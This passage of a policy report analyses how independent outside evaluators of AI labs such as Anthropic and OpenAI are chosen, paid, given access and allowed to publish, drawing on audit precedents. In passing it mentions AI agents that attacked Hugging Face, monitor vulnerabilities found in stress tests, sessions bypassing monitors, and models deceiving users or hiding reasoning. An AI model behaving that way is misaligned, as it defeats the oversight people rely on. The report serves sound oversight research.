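A second tester can also get a lower score. OpenAI said in December 2024 that its o3 model had solved more than 25 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI tested the released version and measured about 10 per cent. OpenAI may have used more computing power, and the two organisations used different versions of the model and the problem set. A company advertising a model's ability has reason to look for the settings that produce the highest score. It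 has less reason to when a high score would require stronger safeguards, so a second tester is especially useful then.

### What the reviews have achieved

Outside reviewers have been most clearly successful at getting specific errors corrected. METR's review of gpt-oss led OpenAI to fix a faulty biology test, and CAISI's work led the company to close two security holes. METR's *Updates* lists three-week stress tests of monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI in which testers found several new vulnerabilities. Companies can hardly dispute a fault that a tester has demonstrated, and they have an obvious interest in fixing it.

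Reviewers have also revealed what the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to achieve, and shown that Anthropic's unreleased models were improving faster than its public ones suggested. METR's November assessment disclosed when Anthropic finished training three unreleased models.

In all five of its reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's view that the risk was low or very low. These conclusions deserve less weight than five independent confirmations would, because the same organisation reviewed the same company each time, and in May it reused some evidence from an earlier review. If METR and Anthropic share a mistaken idea of what dangerous misalignment looks like, METR would probably miss the mistake in a sixth review too.

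The Hugging Face investigators did not examine how the agents learned to behave as they did or whether the agents would have caused more serious harm. None of the reviews described here tested whether someone could steal a laboratory's weights, and the assessors who began working inside OpenAI in November have not yet reported.

### Which companies took part

The companies that admit outside reviewers are a self-selected group. METR lists 22 risk assessments between March 2023 and September 2026 and marks 19 of them as partnerships. Every partnership involved OpenAI, Anthropic or both, and Google and Meta appear only through the Frontier Risk Report. The other three assessments covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba and were done without a company's involvement. METR lists no assessment of an xAI model, although it says xAI has provided access and computing credits.

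The four companies in the Frontier Risk Report also had the four highest grades in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index. Some overlap is to be expected, because the index takes outside testing into account. But it also suggests that reviewers have mostly examined companies that were already more careful, or at least more open. If agents at those four companies could plausibly start a rogue deployment, there is little reason to expect better of the rest. However, low risk at Anthropic is almost no evidence of low risk at a company that has never let a reviewer in.

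## Who chooses, pays and edits the auditor

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made his pledge on 12 September and said evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Sam Altman promised that day that OpenAI would do the same, and NPR quotes his phrase "employee-like access". Days later, OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence".

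Two people who knew about the negotiations that followed these promises told Reuters, in a report carried by The Indian Express, that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information.

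Five questions help to show how independent an outside assessment is:

1. Who selects the assessor?
2. Who pays?
3. Who sets the scope, including what the assessor may see?
4. Who controls what the assessor publishes?
5. Who can end the arrangement?

Choosing the auditor, paying the auditor and editing the auditor's report each give the company a separate way to influence the result, even if every assessor is honest. Suppose ten honest, competent assessors would estimate the same risk at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 per cent, an average of 5.5 per cent. If the company knows roughly how strict each one is and picks one of the three most lenient, the published estimate will average 2 per cent.

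An assessor can also be independent of a company in some ways but not others. For example, a nonprofit that refuses the company's money may still lose access if the company dislikes its report.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. OpenAI announced its four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR, Apollo, Transluce (a nonprofit laboratory that studies model behaviour) and Goodfire (a company that analyses the inner workings of models).

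| Arrangement | Task and time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Broad risk assessment by six people | Similar to Anthropic's own risk staff, but without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly |
| Anthropic, second tier | Wider than the first tier | More information than the first tier | No approval needed; redactions that the evaluator can dispute publicly |
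| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | One chapter of the August risk report | Enough for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve |
| OpenAI, Apollo | Six people for four months, on covert subversion | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, approved staff | Redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| OpenAI, Goodfire | Analysis of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |
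| OpenAI, METR | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, training episodes, monitoring records | Public reporting; OpenAI's standard practice is to redact confidential information |
| OpenAI, Transluce | Six weeks from early December, on alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts, safety cases | Redactions, and no results on internal-only models |

**Selection.** Both companies chose their own assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI must also approve each member of the Transluce team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company has good reason to keep spies and rivals' employees away from its models, but it could use the same power to exclude a known critic, and outsiders would find it hard to tell why someone was excluded.

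**Payment.** METR takes no money from Anthropic or other AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. METR relies on donations from individuals and philanthropic organisations, and on public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Transluce is not taking payment for its pilot either, though OpenAI covers the computing, devices and office space.

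Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic announced. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies say they each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic considers pooled or government funding better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use Claude, which gives it another reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

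METR's six evaluators can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture of its models because it fears leaks, but that the company says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when they really matter. At OpenAI, Transluce can ask for more access as it works, but OpenAI decides. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, so readers can see that a question went unanswered instead of assuming that the answer was good.

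The companies differ most in their rules for assessors' conversations with staff. Clubic reports that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. OpenAI gives Apollo a list of approved employees. If anyone else contacts Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. An engineer who knows about a serious fault may still keep quiet if management will hear about the meeting beforehand.

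Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can remove passages that fall into narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly that a cut was excessive without revealing the removed text.

OpenAI's restrictions go further. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes terms that bar Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a monitor was off for a weekend. If the logs do not show this and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it also lets OpenAI block true statements that only its staff can support.

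Transluce may test at least one internal-only model but cannot publish results about it. If that model deceived users twice as often as the released ones, the public would read only about the released ones. This gap is serious because outsiders cannot test an internal model themselves. OpenAI's board would learn more, since the complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety for the OpenAI Foundation.

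Apollo's and Transluce's assessments end after a fixed time, and OpenAI can decide whether to invite them back. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is also voluntary. No outside authority appointed these assessors or ordered either company to keep them.

The terms improved during 2026. In a pilot at OpenAI that ended on 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report. It also reports that the two organisations agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. By November, Transluce could say publicly whether redactions had affected its conclusions.

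OpenAI still has not delivered what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but noted that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge. OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

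### What evaluators asked for

A proposed standard did exist. On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent and keep full editorial control. AI companies do not own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and do not make payment depend on the findings.
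2. Each company hosts several evaluators with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, terms and findings, and can speak directly to the company's board. Redactions are limited in time and protect only certain interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
4. Companies do not retaliate, for example with lawsuits, and funding continues even if the findings are unflattering.
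5. Evaluators get the same access as senior staff who do comparable risk work, including candid one-to-one conversations.

METR's terms at Anthropic come fairly close to this. One departure is that they exclude architecture, whereas the letter lets companies withhold customers' and other third parties' data but not their own secrets. SecureBio's terms are much further from it, because Anthropic must approve what SecureBio publishes. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves this right with new evaluators while they learn how its models operate and both sides establish a working relationship. It says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the current review.

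Accenture's position is hard to reconcile with the first condition, unless its other business with Anthropic is too small to count as significant. OpenAI's terms for Apollo and Transluce do not meet the fifth condition, and the ban on publishing results about internal models conflicts with the third. OpenAI does better on access to the board, because Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to the Safety and Security Committee.

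Many of the signatories have an interest in the letter's conditions because they run or work for evaluation organisations, which would benefit from better access and secure funding. They are also in a weak bargaining position. Jacob Steinhardt, Transluce's chief executive, signed the letter in a personal capacity, and two months later his organisation accepted access well below the letter's fifth condition. If Transluce had refused, OpenAI could have looked for another assessor. The conditions will become a minimum in practice only if all qualified evaluators refuse to work for less, or if a law requires them.

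### Why the companies want control

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Both companies also worry that evaluators could carry secrets to a rival, according to the people who spoke to Reuters.

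This fear is reasonable because METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and someone who learned a better way to train models at one company would still know it when working with the other. Anthropic has responded by separating the six evaluators from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the six are doing.

The negotiators also discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Both measures would protect secrets but somewhat weaken the assessment. Staff are less likely to speak openly with an observer in the room. The ban would reduce the already small supply of qualified evaluators and make it harder to compare two companies' safeguards.

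A more basic difficulty is that the same fact can be both a trade secret and important evidence about risk. For example, if a new architecture lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, competitors would like to copy the architecture, and anyone who relies on reading the model's reasoning needs to know about it.

METR's work on the pace of Anthropic's research shows why it matters who sees the unpublished version of a report. In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding a factor of two overall "seems plausible". METR calculated from figures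 in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but it conveyed more confidence than the company had. The public learned this because an outsider had read both versions and was able to publish the difference.

The case for secrecy justifies withholding some details from the public, but the company need not have the final say over which ones. A neutral reader with security clearance from the company could see the disputed passage and decide whether it falls into a category that may be withheld.

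### Is an invited evaluator a real check?

SE Gyges titled a September 2026 essay *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* A good deal supports the answer no.

An evaluator that depends on invitations has a reason to avoid displeasing the companies that issue them. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR acknowledged in its Frontier Risk Report that it needs good relationships with the companies. The Hugging Face investigators said that fear of deterring future invitations had influenced their drafting.

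METR also has no power to enforce its findings. If it found Anthropic's safeguards inadequate, it could publish the finding, but Anthropic could continue training the model. The company still benefits from being able to say that independent experts are reviewing its work, and a legislator who hears this may conclude that regulation is less urgent.

Personal ties are a further concern. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, which received grants from Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders at the time, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works for Anthropic. These ties do not show that METR softened any finding. But people who share friends, funders and ideas about AI may also share blind spots, and a conflict-of-interest disclosure that covers only money and shareholdings would not reveal that risk.

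Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that a six-person team would spend most of its time just keeping up with the company's documents. He said that in large security audits, two auditors find real faults in the areas they reach but leave the rest unexamined. If 2,000 people at a laboratory each produced one relevant page a day, each of the six would have to read more than 330 pages a day before doing any tests of their own.

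Defenders of METR can answer some of these concerns by pointing to its record. It judged the evidence in one of Anthropic's chapters inadequate, and it said a public report understated how fast the company's research was accelerating. An evaluator that wanted only to be invited back would probably have been less critical. METR's income also doesn't come from the companies, so it could survive losing access to one of them, though it would lose much of its purpose.

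Evaluators lack power, but their published findings can still lead others to act. A regulator can open an inquiry, an investor can ask questions and an employee can decide to speak. METR's findings give these people information they would not otherwise have. The AI Evaluator Forum accepts in its letter that embedded evaluators cannot replace other oversight, which is the right response to a company that uses such evaluators as an argument against regulation.

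The sceptics are more persuasive about reassuring findings than about critical ones. When an invited evaluator criticises its host, readers have good reason to believe it, because the evaluator had an incentive to say less. To see why a clean report deserves more caution, suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a company has a serious fault. An independent evaluator with full access would report a real fault 90 per cent of the time, while one with limited access that hopes to be invited back would report it 60 per cent of the time. Neither reports faults that do not exist. A clean report from the first evaluator lowers the chance of a fault to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.50), or about 9 per cent. A clean report from the second lowers it only to 0.20/(0.20 + 0.50), or about 29 per cent.

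Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI offer each assessor different terms or decide much of what they examine. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. The criticism of the terms is sound, but it does not show that the assessments are worthless. If Apollo finds a training task that rewarded deception, that finding will be important whoever chose Apollo.

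### Evidence from other kinds of audit

Embedded AI evaluation is too new for anyone to have measured how selection and payment affect its results. Other industries have much longer experience.

#### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain factories had to commission private auditors to measure their pollution. Each factory chose its auditor and paid the bill. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test an alternative for two years. They took 473 factories and randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system, which made four changes:

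- The factory no longer chose its auditor, who was assigned at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent engineers measured a random sample of the same sites again.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were more accurate earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, which is soot and dust in the air, but the engineers' measurements put the true figure at 59 per cent. Auditors had reported a suspicious number of readings just below the limit. Under the new system, they were 80 per cent less likely to pass a reading that broke the rules, and the factories responded by polluting less. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

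The trial is strong evidence that the way auditors are chosen and paid can corrupt an audit, because the factories were assigned to the two groups at random. But the researchers made the changes together, so the trial does not show how much each contributed. The auditors were also measuring something that a second team could check with the same instruments. A second team could similarly check how many AI sessions bypassed a monitor, or a model's score on a fixed test, but no second measurement can settle whether misalignment risk is "low".

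The result also applies better to Accenture than to METR. Anthropic does not pay METR a fee, so the trial is not direct evidence about an assessor that depends on the company only for access. It is an open question whether wanting to keep that access distorts findings as much as money does.

#### Arthur Andersen and Enron

The American energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after it admitted overstating its profits by almost $600 million over several years. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work.

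Andersen's staff had permanent offices in Enron's headquarters, the same continuing presence that embedded evaluators are now getting. That presence did not make them more critical. When Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen removed him from his role reviewing the account.

Enron's fees were less than 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so on paper the firm could easily have afforded to lose the client, but the career of the partner who led the audit depended on it. Judging whether Accenture is independent of Anthropic therefore requires knowing how much of Faculty's evaluation business comes from Anthropic and who decides on the evaluators' promotions, as well as how Anthropic's payments compare with Accenture's total revenue.

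The comparison is imperfect because Enron's managers actively deceived investors, whereas most of the documented errors in AI companies' reports look like honest mistakes. But Andersen worked under detailed accounting standards and risked heavy legal liability, and AI evaluators face no equivalent restraints. After the scandal, Congress barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit, moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of the board, and created a body to inspect auditors' work. Companies still pay their auditors, which the reforms treated as tolerable if there were other safeguards.

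#### Supervisors inside banks

Anthropic prefers to compare embedded evaluators with bank examiners. Regulators station staff in the largest banks because a bank understands its own risks better than any outsider does. Anthropic concedes that the parallel is imperfect, as Clubic reports. A bank cannot choose its examiners, send them home or refuse them its records, and the regulator can order it to change its practices. METR works on site at Anthropic but has no comparable powers.

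Even bank examiners can become too deferential. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. His 2009 report described staff who deferred to the banks and were afraid to speak up. Legal powers also achieve little if supervisors don't use them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Its supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them in time.

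*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares American banks that received more supervision because they were among the largest in their Federal Reserve district with similar banks that were not among the largest in theirs. The more closely supervised banks held less risky loans, but did not grow more slowly or earn less. This suggests that close supervision can reduce risk without holding a company back, at least when the supervisors have legal authority.

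### Remedies

#### Random assignment

A neutral body could keep a list of qualified assessors and pick one at random for each assessment. In the example of ten assessors, the expected estimate would rise from 2 per cent back to 5.5 per cent. Assessors would also gain nothing by pleasing the company, because a lenient report would not improve their chance of being picked again.

Gujarat had enough auditors to assign them at random, but frontier AI may not. If only three organisations can assess biological risk and two are already working for a competitor, only one can be assigned. Random assignment is more practical for smaller decisions, such as which of a company's claims an assessor checks this quarter, or which assessor repeats a colleague's test.

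#### Pooled funding

Companies could pay into a common fund, and an independent board could hire the assessors. The companies could afford this. Twenty assessments a year at $1 million each would cost $20 million, a tenth of the average yearly amount that Anthropic itself expects to invest alongside Accenture.

With a pool, an assessor's income no longer depends on satisfying one company. This works only if the companies do not control the board, since all of them might prefer lenient assessors. A pool would change little for METR and Transluce, which already work without a fee, and it would not stop a company from refusing access or cutting parts of a report.

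#### Repeat checks by a second auditor

In a repeat check, a second team examines the same evidence without seeing the first team's conclusions. This can deter dishonesty as well as reveal mistakes. Suppose an assessor could gain $1 million in future work by hiding a fault. If a second team checks one report in five and finds a hidden fault 80 per cent of the time, the chance of exposure is 16 per cent. The assessor would then lose money on average by hiding the fault only if exposure cost more than $6.25 million. If a second team checked every report, that threshold would fall to $1.25 million.

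ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a different task for each of OpenAI's four assessors. Together they can examine more this way, but none repeats another's checks, so if Transluce misses a faulty test, none of the others has the job of finding it. A company could add a repeat check fairly cheaply by letting a second organisation draw a fresh sample from the records the first one used. The two teams should have different methods and, ideally, different funders, because otherwise they may make the same mistake.

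#### Public appointment

Only a public authority can fully answer the fifth question. If the law gives an inspector the right to enter, the company cannot keep the inspector out after a bad report. The authority could employ inspectors itself or appoint outside experts, as the European Commission already may. Proposals for licensed verification bodies would be a step in the same direction.

But governments have their own interests. A government that wants its companies to beat foreign competitors may appoint inspectors who will not slow them down, and an office can lose its experts when the administration changes. Public appointment also helps less if the inspector can report only to the government. The law would have to guarantee that findings are published and require a neutral person to rule on redactions within a fixed time.

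Different assessors need different remedies. For a paid firm such as Accenture, pooled funding and a ban on other business with the company it assesses would remove the most obvious conflict of interest. METR's position is weak because Anthropic can end its access and makes the final decision on redactions. A legal right of access and an outside ruling on disputed redactions would therefore help METR more than a change in who pays. Repeat checks would be useful for both and could begin on a small scale without a new law or more auditors.
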